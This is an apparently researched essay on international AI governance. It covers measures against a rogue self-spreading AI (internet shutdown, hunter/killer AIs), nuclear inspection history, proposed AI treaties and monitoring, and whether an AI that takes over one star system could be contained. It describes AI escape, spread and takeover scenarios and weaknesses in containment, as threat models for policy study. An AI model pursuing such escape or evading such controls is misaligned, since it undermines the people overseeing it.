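Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. One way is to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but this would require controlling many large companies at once, most of them probably outside the United States. Another is to shut down the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run it, nine of them based in the United States, which might make a rapid shutdown easier.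 But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most names would keep working for about a day. The AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks complete disconnection would be physically impossible in any useful time. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power stations. It would also leave existing copies of the AI in place, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

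The third measure is to send other AI after the rogue one. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. He also considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and remove it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while its target might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a hunter with enough independence to win might also escape human control, and strict limits to prevent that could make it lose.

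Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests that governments might combine measures, with electromagnetic pulses as a last resort, but accepts that even a combination might fail. He tentatively concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing such an AI from spreading is of the greatest importance, and that countries should plan a joint response before a crisis.

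Joint planning would make less destructive responses possible. Cloud companies in many countries could search for the same model and close the accounts running it, and governments could cut power to individual data centres. These measures would work best in the first days, while there were few copies and their hosts were still willing and able to cooperate.

### Keeping a project stopped

Stopping a project once doesn't prevent its owner from starting again. Suppose an authority destroyed a site with 100,000 chips and the owner needed 20 months to replace it, the time Huawei spent on its first AI building at Horinger. The second project would need only about 16,000 chips for the same capability if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about 5,000 if they improved sixfold. The owner would also know what had revealed the first site.

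If an attack leaves the researchers alive and free, they will still know their method. An authority could keep watching them and the supply of chips, but it would have to do so for as long as the method remained dangerous. If the researchers had published the method, the authority would also have to watch everyone else who could use it.

Finished weights are harder to contain, because anyone who has a copy can skip the training. If the authority had a 90 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding all of 10 copies and about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding all of 50. It could still take away the chips that people might use to run the model, but this becomes harder as the model needs fewer chips.

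Some forms of sabotage would make this problem worse. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending MAIM counts stealing a rival's weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The theft might reassure a government that mainly fears falling behind, but an authority trying to keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands would then have a second owner to stop.

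## Proposed international monitoring and the record of arms inspection

Keeping a dangerous project stopped for years is a job for a permanent institution. The closest existing examples are the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical sites. Their inspectors have dealt for decades with governments that wanted to cheat, and some cheated undetected for years.

### How nuclear inspectors define "in time"

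The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to declare its nuclear material and admit the agency's inspectors.

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA sets an amount that they should not miss. This *significant quantity* is roughly the amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", according to the official definition quoted in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker notes that critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting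 a diversion.

The other goal is timeliness. The IAEA defines *detection time* as the maximum time allowed between a diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this should roughly equal the time a state would need to make the material into bomb parts, assuming it had prepared everything else beforehand. Inspectors therefore visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. If they discovered a diversion at the very end of the detection time, other countries would have no time left to respond. The standard protects those countries only if inspectors usually find diversions sooner, or if the risk of discovery deters states from cheating.

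### Iraq, Syria and North Korea

Baker finds no known case of a state trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under regular inspection. States that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead, and until the 1990s inspectors had little power to look for them. The negotiators apparently assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites. They also thought that few countries could master the technology alone, and that no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked.

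Iraq exploited this gap by running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The programme nearly succeeded, and the agency discovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had failed to detect the programme, so governments can't be blamed for not acting on it earlier.

The IAEA also missed a reactor in Syria. Israel learned of the building through its own intelligence and bombed it in 2007 without waiting for anyone to check its evidence. Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after the attack, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been one. The later investigation did show how documents can contradict a cover story. Syria said that some suspicious material was for radiation shielding in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

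Detection worked in North Korea. Soon after inspections began in 1992, the IAEA found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, and American intelligence pointed inspectors to undeclared sites. Years of diplomacy probably slowed the programme, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the first finding. Governments had plenty of time to act. But the IAEA can only report a violation to the United Nations, the treaty sets no penalties, and no government was willing to do what was needed to stop the programme.

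Great powers have had the same difficulty with each other. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile banned by their 1987 treaty about five years after work on the missile began. American officials later said Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, so the warning probably came early enough to matter. The United States eventually responded by leaving the treaty, which freed it to build such missiles too but did not remove the Russian ones.

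### The inspection that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger power than the IAEA had in Iraq. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused country can't block it alone.

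In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member demanded a challenge inspection, so there is no record of whether such inspections work. Routine inspections of declared sites went ahead, and countries verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they had declared. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheats. But governments may also have been reluctant to accuse others, because they might have had to reveal a source and would have looked foolish if inspectors found nothing. An AI authority with the power to conduct challenge inspections could have the same problem, especially if its members accused one another only when they were almost certain.

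### What carries over to AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large training runs. Nuclear inspectors have had to protect industrial secrets, check private companies as well as governments, and track items that also have peaceful uses. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. If data centre owners can get comparable protection for their models, secrecy need not prevent inspections.

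Nuclear inspectors' counting methods also apply to AI hardware. Nuclear inspectors look for a large theft from a few containers by measuring many of them roughly, and for small thefts from many containers by measuring a random sample precisely. Inspectors of AI hardware could count every rack in a data hall and open a few. The chip industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry, so they would have fewer places to start counting.

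AI development leaves much weaker physical evidence than nuclear work. Nuclear work scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces with a cloth, even long after the equipment has gone. They found unexplained uranium particles this way at three suspected sites in Iran. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. Nobody can yet use such measurements to prove to every expert's satisfaction that an AI will be harmless.

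The significant quantity for AI would also have to keep falling. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI falls every year. An AI treaty with a fixed limit would soon allow enough chips to build one.

An AI authority may also have to depend on its most powerful members for information. According to Baker's review, the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In three of them it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the war. The best intelligence on secret AI projects would probably come from the United States and China, which are also the countries most able to run such projects.

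Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest nuclear inspection systems, including the one the IAEA introduced after Iraq. But few states have tested these systems, and a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in the record. The newer system also has large gaps. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 190 countries under IAEA safeguards had accepted the additional protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access. After more than half a century of practice, the agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

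Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, which frightened governments into strengthening the inspection system. An AI authority could also learn from a near miss, but if escalation is as dangerous as its members fear, the authority might not survive an actual failure.

### Where the proposals set their limits

Most proposals for AI would limit the size of training runs, but the limits vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four give figures. These four would ban single runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. If algorithms improve threefold a year, in just over six years a run of 10^24 operations will achieve what takes 10^27 today, so even a limit that now seems far too strict could become far too loose.

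### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The lowest of these limits appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last decades, until researchers had worked out how to make such an AI safe.

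The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. A technical body would organise inspections and pass everything it learned to both governments. Each government would also continue its own spying, since neither would rely on the other's word.

Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not add more than 10^23 operations of training. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The owner would have to show them the code and data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

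Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register larger groups, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had watched their destruction, so nobody could hide good chips by reporting them as scrap.

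Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same rate, 10,000 would need about 28 hours and 100,000 less than three. A run a hundred times larger would take 100,000 chips about 12 days. Monthly visits like the IAEA's would therefore be far too rare, and the draft gives inspectors continuous access to declared chips. Crossing the limit would not be an immediate disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level they consider dangerous.

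Undeclared sites are harder to detect, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They expect domestic police, sales records and informants to reveal smaller ones. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, since either could make a secret project easier to hide.

A government that suspected another could demand an explanation, which would be due within five days. If the Council then called for a challenge inspection, the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, so inspecting a project spread over more than 20 sites could use up the year's allowance unless the Council raised it.

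The decision to inspect could cause more trouble than the inspection itself. Under the AI draft, it needs a consensus of the Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A government whose request was vetoed would have to drop the matter or move on to sanctions and, eventually, force. The chemical convention avoids such vetoes by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection.

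The draft allows any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the site, preferably after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council have failed. The attacker would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit one of its own data centres, so this part would work best against weaker countries.

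Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the world's AI chips. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others far more time to intervene. The proposal instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, but this means a country could abandon the treaty with a large stock of chips ready to use.

The draft treaty's proponents accept that a government could abuse central records of chips and researchers, but argue that an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. They think the draft would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but it mainly controls training and is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. If models that could do that research already existed, members would need much more intrusive controls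 on their use. Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research suggests that this deadline is close, though people still directed the company's work.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's central demand as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that reaching superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development at roughly today's level, whereas Plan A would let AI advance much further under supervision.

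The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that either government could audit. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose writer contributed to the plan, says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, estimate that the equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

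Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would check what those companies were doing. This arrangement is easier to accept because an American official would never give orders to a Chinese company. But if China refused to enforce the rules on that company, the United States would have no world regulator to appeal to.

From the early 2030s, companies would train more capable models under a limit that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs would then work on making more powerful ones safe. Around 2040, if researchers were very confident of success, governments would give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and development towards superintelligence would resume. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in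 2030 without such a deal.

Plan A has more safeguards than the treaty draft against an AI that acts without permission. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The designers don't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

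The plan has a time limit because its designers expect the deal to fail eventually. Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. The hidden 1.5 per cent or so of the world's chips could become dangerous after a decade or more. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous AI, neither government could be sure that the other did not have one.

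If the deal collapsed, the governments would destroy the computing power they had added under it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each side could hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips, or each could build its new data centres in a third country near its rival. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's buildings without killing anyone or attacking the other's territory. This could return both sides to roughly the number of chips they had before the deal, but not to the same level of danger, because they would still have the better algorithms.

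### Objections to Plan A

The political objection is that the scenario assumes an American government that makes only good decisions. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges this and calls parts of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy". The scenario's designers wanted to describe the best course they could think of, so that people could compare politicians' proposals with it and have a plan ready in a crisis. They tried to make the other countries behave realistically. China, for example, might sign because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing.

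That argument is more persuasive in Beijing than in Washington, because the United States would be giving up a lead. It would have to believe that the race was more dangerous than parity with China. Scher and colleagues face the same problem and acknowledge that the United States would lose its advantage under their treaty. Both groups expect fear of AI to change minds, and the break-ins of 2026 may have helped.

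Other countries might object that two governments would be deciding for everyone. Under Plan A, they would join as less than full voting members in return for a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the AIs. Astral Codex Ten says their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. That could change if training became cheap enough, and a country that had never had a real vote might then feel little obligation to comply.

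In the online discussion that followed Plan A's release, one reader argued that controls on big data centres can't prevent extinction if scientists may still publish a method that works on ordinary computers. The reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another participant answered that Plan A does try to slow the improvement of algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though the project might accept stricter rules if there were support for them and a way to reduce the harm.

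Secrecy would also create a verification problem. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories saw a very efficient new algorithm that nobody was allowed to publish. Both governments would then know it, and either could run it secretly on a few chips. Publishing the algorithm would let more people notice the danger and prepare for it, but it would also let more people misuse it, so no rule about publication would remove the risk once the algorithm existed.

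The likelihood of such a method is disputed. One defender of the plan estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found. If that is right, a small laboratory is unlikely to overtake the supervised projects. The critics worry that a new kind of AI might not follow this pattern, and past data can't rule that out.

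Another group of critics would reverse the plan's treatment of chips by severely restricting the supply of computing power while letting research continue. One of them thought this could gain 15 to 30 years, and Gan's model gives some support to limiting chips. Others prefer a halt lasting decades, which the scenario calls Plan S. The AI Futures Project concedes that this might be better than Plan A.

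### An agency for AI

A third design would copy the IAEA more directly. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an international agency to oversee the training and running of AI. Owners of large computing systems would tell their own government and the agency how much computation they used. Later, the hardware would report directly to the agency, which would make it harder for owners to lie.

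Members would agree on limits and write them into their own laws. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips, while members would get technical help. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, which would correct the main flaw in copying the significant quantity. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, though, Aguirre's proposal would ban only runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the treaty draft, and would regulate computing systems at least as fast as about 1,000 H100s.

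Such an agency would also have the IAEA's weakness in enforcement. If it referred a violation by the United States or China to the Security Council, the accused country could veto any response.

### What each design could catch

The entries in this table are judgements about how each design would work if governments carried it out competently.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Agency in *Keep the Future Human* | In place in December 2026 |
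|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project | Probably, if large | Probably, if large | Only if its chips report their use or someone informs | Only through national intelligence or luck |
| Declared developer breaking the rules | Yes, often before training starts | Yes, once the equipment works | Yes, if the reports are honest or automatic | Sometimes, mostly with the developer's help |
| Small group | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
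| AI acting without permission | Sometimes, during supervised training | Often, inside guarded data centres | Rarely | Sometimes, by the developer or a victim |
| How soon | Chip register within 120 days, then continuous checks | One to two years to prepare, then continuous checks | As often as owners or chips report | Days to months |
| Who may act | The Council, or any member as a last resort | Each government against its own companies | Each government under agreed limits | Each government under its own laws |
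| Largest gap | Models that already exist | Hidden chips as algorithms improve | Projects below its high limits | Projects abroad |

All three proposals are strongest against big companies and states because they start from chips and large data centres. An authority that had to stop every emerging advanced AI would also have to find small cases, such as a start-up with 16 chips or a stolen model running on a rented server. The treaty's ban on research and Plan A's slowdown might delay when such groups become dangerous, but neither provides a reliable way to find them afterwards.

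### What exists by December 2026

The European Union has the strongest public powers over general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train normally counts as a systemic risk. Its developer has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, examine the model itself, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order the model off the European market.

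That last power would matter to a company with millions of European customers, but much less to a covert project, which has none. The Act also does not apply to purely military systems, and European officials have little power over a company abroad that keeps a model for its own research.

Outside evaluators working within a company can see such models. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were probably the closest thing so far to the embedded auditors in Scher and colleagues' draft, who would come from the American and Chinese governments. But METR could not stop a training run, and no government had promised to stop one on its advice.

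The White House accord and the incident channel between the United States and China could be useful beginnings, though neither gives anyone a right to inspect. Scher and colleagues would start with measures to build trust and add inspections later. Baker recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with powers that members can extend quickly when they see the need. The IAEA grew this way, starting with small research reactors. Its inspectors got broad powers to look for secret sites only with the protocol of 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded.

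## What distance does to a galactic authority

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, an accused country has 24 hours to admit inspectors, and an aircraft can reach any country in that time. If people settle other star systems, the request for an inspection will itself take years to arrive, because even the nearest star is 4.2 light years away. (A light year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres.)

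### How far a central authority can reach

Suppose the authority has its headquarters in one star system and a dangerous project begins at a distance *r*. News of the project reaches headquarters at the speed of light, *c*, at best. The authority then sends a force at speed *v*. Even if it notices the project at once and takes no time to decide, it can act within a time *T* only if

*r*/*c* + *r*/*v* ≤ *T*

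The greatest distance at which it can still act in time is therefore

reach = *T* ÷ (1/*c* + 1/*v*)

The table uses the 18-month escalation from Gan's model.

| Speed of the force | Reach within 18 months | Shortest possible response at the nearest star |
|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 0.75 light years | 8.4 years |
| 80% of light speed | 0.67 light years | 9.5 years |
| 50% of light speed | 0.5 light years | 12.6 years |
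| 10% of light speed | 0.14 light years | 46 years |

Installing an off switch at the site beforehand would not extend the authority's reach beyond 0.75 light years, because the order to use it also travels at light speed. If 18 months were only the average time for escalation, the chance of it taking at least 8.4 years would be about 0.4 per cent. Even an escalation of 15.5 years would give a reach of only 7.75 light years, enough for a few of the nearest stars in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

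Distance is much less of a problem within one planetary system, since light takes only about four hours to reach Neptune. Moving a force is slower. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, put the speed of existing space probes at about a ten-thousandth of light speed. At that speed, a force could get roughly as far as Saturn within 18 months, but would need on the order of 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) argues that a federation could expand from one planet to several, but that delays make a federation of star systems far more doubtful.

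Headquarters would also struggle to detect an AI project directly, because a star like the Sun gives out about two billion billion times as much power as the data centre at Horinger uses (about 170 MW). The authority would have to rely on reports from people in the other system, who might be running the project themselves.

Regional offices would not solve the problem of distance, at least in our part of the galaxy, because an office in one system could not reach even the next star in time. A central authority therefore can't stop an escalation in another system, but it might still be able to contain the resulting AI before it spreads.

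### Stone's case for governing first and leaving later

Jordan Stone (2025), a PhD student, accepts in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* the common view that settling space is insurance against local disasters, because an asteroid that destroys one planet spares the others. But he worries about disasters that could destroy a civilisation of any size, wherever they began. These include a hostile superintelligence, self-replicating machines and *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at light speed and tear apart all matter in its path.

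Each new settlement gives such a disaster another place to begin. Stone argues that with enough independent settlements and enough time, even a very unlikely disaster becomes almost certain to happen somewhere, and that a single one could end the whole civilisation. He is sure that superintelligence is possible, and puts the chance that a hostile one would end a galactic civilisation at 80 per cent. His figure for self-replicating machines is 75 per cent. He describes these figures as best guesses, and told readers that the "probably" in his title meant just over 50 per cent.

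To prevent these disasters, a government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, be impossible to overthrow or avoid, and deal with any aliens it met. It would also need to know every route to disaster, observe anyone who started down one and have the power to stop them. Stone comments that these three requirements "basically describe God". He would ban interstellar travel until someone had solved the problem, because settlers who had already left could drift away from the rules or reject them.

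In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the researcher Anders Sandberg said he also expects people to disperse until they can no longer coordinate. He suggests deciding beforehand on some things that should be true for all our descendants. Those decisions would have to last, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) points out that an interstellar mission would need unprecedented ways to pass management and knowledge from one generation to the next, with less and less contact with Earth as it travelled.

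In a sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone traces the danger to settlements that are powerful, numerous and free to act independently. Changing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. For example, an enforcer could limit the resources each settlement owned, so that none could start a disaster that needed a star's worth of energy. But the enforcer would have to keep its forces spread out enough to respond quickly and concentrated enough to win. A limit on energy might also do little to stop an AI that could start on a few racks of chips.

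Stone is less certain in the sequel. Depending on the day, he gives a 20 to 70 per cent chance that such disasters are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation. He thinks the most useful work for now is making AI safe.

### How fast settlement could spread

There might be little time to agree on rules once people could leave. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a future civilisation could send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself from an asteroid or planet.

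The energy to launch the probes would come from solar collectors made out of Mercury. Early collectors would power the mining for later ones, so the work would speed up, and automated machines could take the whole planet apart in about 31 years. The most demanding version sends fusion-powered probes at 80 per cent of light speed, and launching them all would take six hours of the Sun's output. If each probe carried a self-replicating machine weighing 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take about 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

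Settling the Milky Way would be a similar project at lower speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes straight to almost every star at once instead of hopping from one to the next, so two or three generations of machines could reach nearly all of them. Travel would take up most of the time. At half the speed of light, crossing the galaxy would take about 200,000 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg show that settlement on such a scale is physically possible, but no one has built any of the main equipment. They consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable.

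If settlers hopped between neighbouring stars, their culture could change at every stop. With direct flights, at most two steps might separate the original civilisation from any colony, which Armstrong and Sandberg think would make settlement easier to control centrally. But that control would depend on what the first probes carried, because later orders would still take years or millennia to arrive.

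### How small risks add up

If *N* systems each have a chance *p* of failing in any year, then over *t* years

expected failures = *N* × *t* × *p*

chance of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−*Ntp*)

Suppose there are 100,000 settled systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per year, where failure means that an AI escapes and nobody in its home system can stop it. The chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent in the first century and 63 per cent over 10,000 years. Over a million years, the expected number of failures is 100.

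Keeping the total risk over a million years near 1 per cent would require each system's yearly chance of failure to be about one in ten trillion. A single system would then fail on average once every ten trillion years, about 700 times the present age of the universe.

Nobody could confirm such a low failure rate by waiting. Even if 100,000 systems survived a million years without a failure, an observer could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly rate per system was below about three in 100 billion, which is 300 times too high. But the philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, notes that although the true risk has to be that small, people can be much less certain that they have achieved it.

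Ord also gives a simple model in which settling more planets first lowers the risk of extinction and then raises it. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle lost planets. The risk of extinction per century is about 10 per cent with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. It is lowest with six. Beyond that, each extra planet adds more danger than protection, and the risk reaches about 63 per cent with a million planets. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, so the model doesn't show how many planets people should settle.

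The total need not grow for ever if the risk keeps falling. If the one-in-a-billion rate halved every thousand years, the chance of any failure over all future time would be about 13 per cent. Ord suggests another approach, which is to make sure that almost no settlement can cause a galactic disaster. Some might contain only machines that gather energy, and others might have people living in low-tech societies or in virtual worlds that cannot affect anything outside them.

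### Whether the failures would be independent

The calculation treats each system in each year as an independent trial. MichaelStJules, another commenter, suspects that Stone relies too much on this kind of independence. He compares the problem to flipping a coin that may be fair or may have heads on both sides. Each head makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed, in which case tails will never come up.

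Similarly, there might be a 50 per cent chance that a rogue AI can never spread between stars, and a 50 per cent chance that the one-in-a-billion rate is correct. The chance of disaster over a million years would then be about 50 per cent rather than nearly 100 per cent. Surviving for a long time would also be good evidence that a rogue AI can never spread between stars. Stone replied that a civilisation would struggle to distinguish a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999 per cent of the time.

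An authority could make the systems less independent by giving them all the same rules and the same AI. One well-tested design might be much safer than 100,000 different ones, though a hidden flaw could affect every system. OscarD thinks this might work but warns that so much uniformity could be bad for liberty and for the variety of ways people might flourish.

Settlements would also be hard to keep uniform. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) argues that long journeys and slow communication could leave each settlement culturally isolated, unless its people lived much longer than a century. Isolated settlers might be less willing to invest in further expansion, which would at least keep *N* smaller.

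A voluntary ban on dangerous machines would work only if everyone observed it. Wright and colleagues criticise explanations for the absence of aliens that commit the "monocultural fallacy" of assuming that every species behaves alike. The same objection applies to settlers, because a single system could break the ban. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) argues that copying errors could also make the machines vary, which would make a galaxy-wide moratorium much less likely.

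The danger of copying errors is disputed. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) estimates that reaching every star would take about 100 billion copies. If one copy in a billion went dangerously wrong, there would be 100 rogue machines. But the paper says a simple check on each copy's instructions might be enough to stop a faulty machine from working. It estimates that, even without careful engineering, the risk of a galaxy-wide "cancer" would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of the disease.

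### Containing an AI that has won one system

If an AI took over a star system and no one there could stop it, it could send out a probe without first dismantling a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission-powered design weighs 35 tonnes and travels at half the speed of light. Launching one would take about as much energy as people now produce in three years. The AI could therefore launch a probe before help arrived from even the nearest star.

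Chasing an escaping probe would be a poor strategy. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) notes that hostile probes would have trouble catching others with the same top speed, and an authority's pursuers would have the same trouble. Even a faster pursuer would start late. If headquarters were 4.2 light years away and the probe fled directly away at 80 per cent of light speed, a pursuer at 99 per cent would catch it 44 years after the probe's launch. By then the probe would be about 39 light years from headquarters and could have stopped somewhere to make copies.

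A warning can overtake the probe because it travels at light speed. If someone sends the warning as the probe leaves, a settlement at distance *r* has a time of *r*/*v* − *r*/*c* to prepare, where *v* is the probe's speed and *c* is the speed of light.

| Speed of the probe | Warning at 4.2 light years | Warning at 100 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.2 years | 100 years |
| 80% of light speed | 1 year | 25 years |
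| 99% of light speed | 15 days | 1 year |

Distance now helps the defenders, because the farthest settlements have the most time to prepare. But someone has to warn them, and an AI in control of the system would have strong reason to prevent that. The neighbouring settlements might have to notice the danger for themselves.

Neighbours could notice a large enough project by its heat. An AI that surrounded its star with solar collectors would make the star glow in infrared. Wright and colleagues cite work from the 1960s and 1970s showing that instruments of that time could detect such a glow several hundred parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years) away. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that probes could avoid this by building smaller collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that a strategic AI would copy itself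 slowly and under tight control, because it would see runaway copies as a major risk. Slow, controlled copying would give neighbours more time but fewer signs of danger.

A civilisation that received a warning would still need a working defence. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that any craft able to cross between stars in a reasonable time is a weapon of mass destruction. At half the speed of light, a 35-tonne probe has the energy of about 116,000 one-megaton bombs. Such a craft could be small and seem almost motionless against the background as it approached. A civilisation confined to a few worlds would be especially vulnerable.

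In his first essay, Stone expects attack to beat defence once technology reaches its limits. He can't imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studies its opponents and redesigns itself. Lukas Finnveden replied in June 2025 that an advanced civilisation could probably watch for weapons built by self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became too powerful. He also suggests that defenders could avoid being hit by moving their equipment unpredictably, because an attacker far away has to concentrate energy on a tiny area. His tactic would suit space stations better than planets, whose orbits an attacker can predict. Finnveden puts the chance that attack has the advantage below 50 per cent, but says he isn't very confident.

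Stone has since moved towards Finnveden's position. In the sequel, he expects physics to favour defence and says self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to resist unless they can first build up strength in uninhabited space. An authority would therefore have to watch empty systems as well as settled ones. Vacuum decay remains an exception, because it would travel at light speed and arrive without warning, and nobody knows of a defence.

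If defence usually wins, an AI takeover of one star system would be a catastrophe for that system but not necessarily for the galaxy. But if 100 such takeovers were expected over a million years, neighbouring systems would have to be able to contain about 9,999 of every 10,000 to keep the total risk of one spreading near 1 per cent.

Moving away doesn't guarantee safety either, because speeds near that of light don't simply add up. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions, each at 70 per cent of light speed, separate at about 94 per cent of light speed as measured from either one, so a signal can still pass between them. Dan Keys made this correction after a commenter suggested that two such probes travelling at nearly light speed would be beyond each other's reach.

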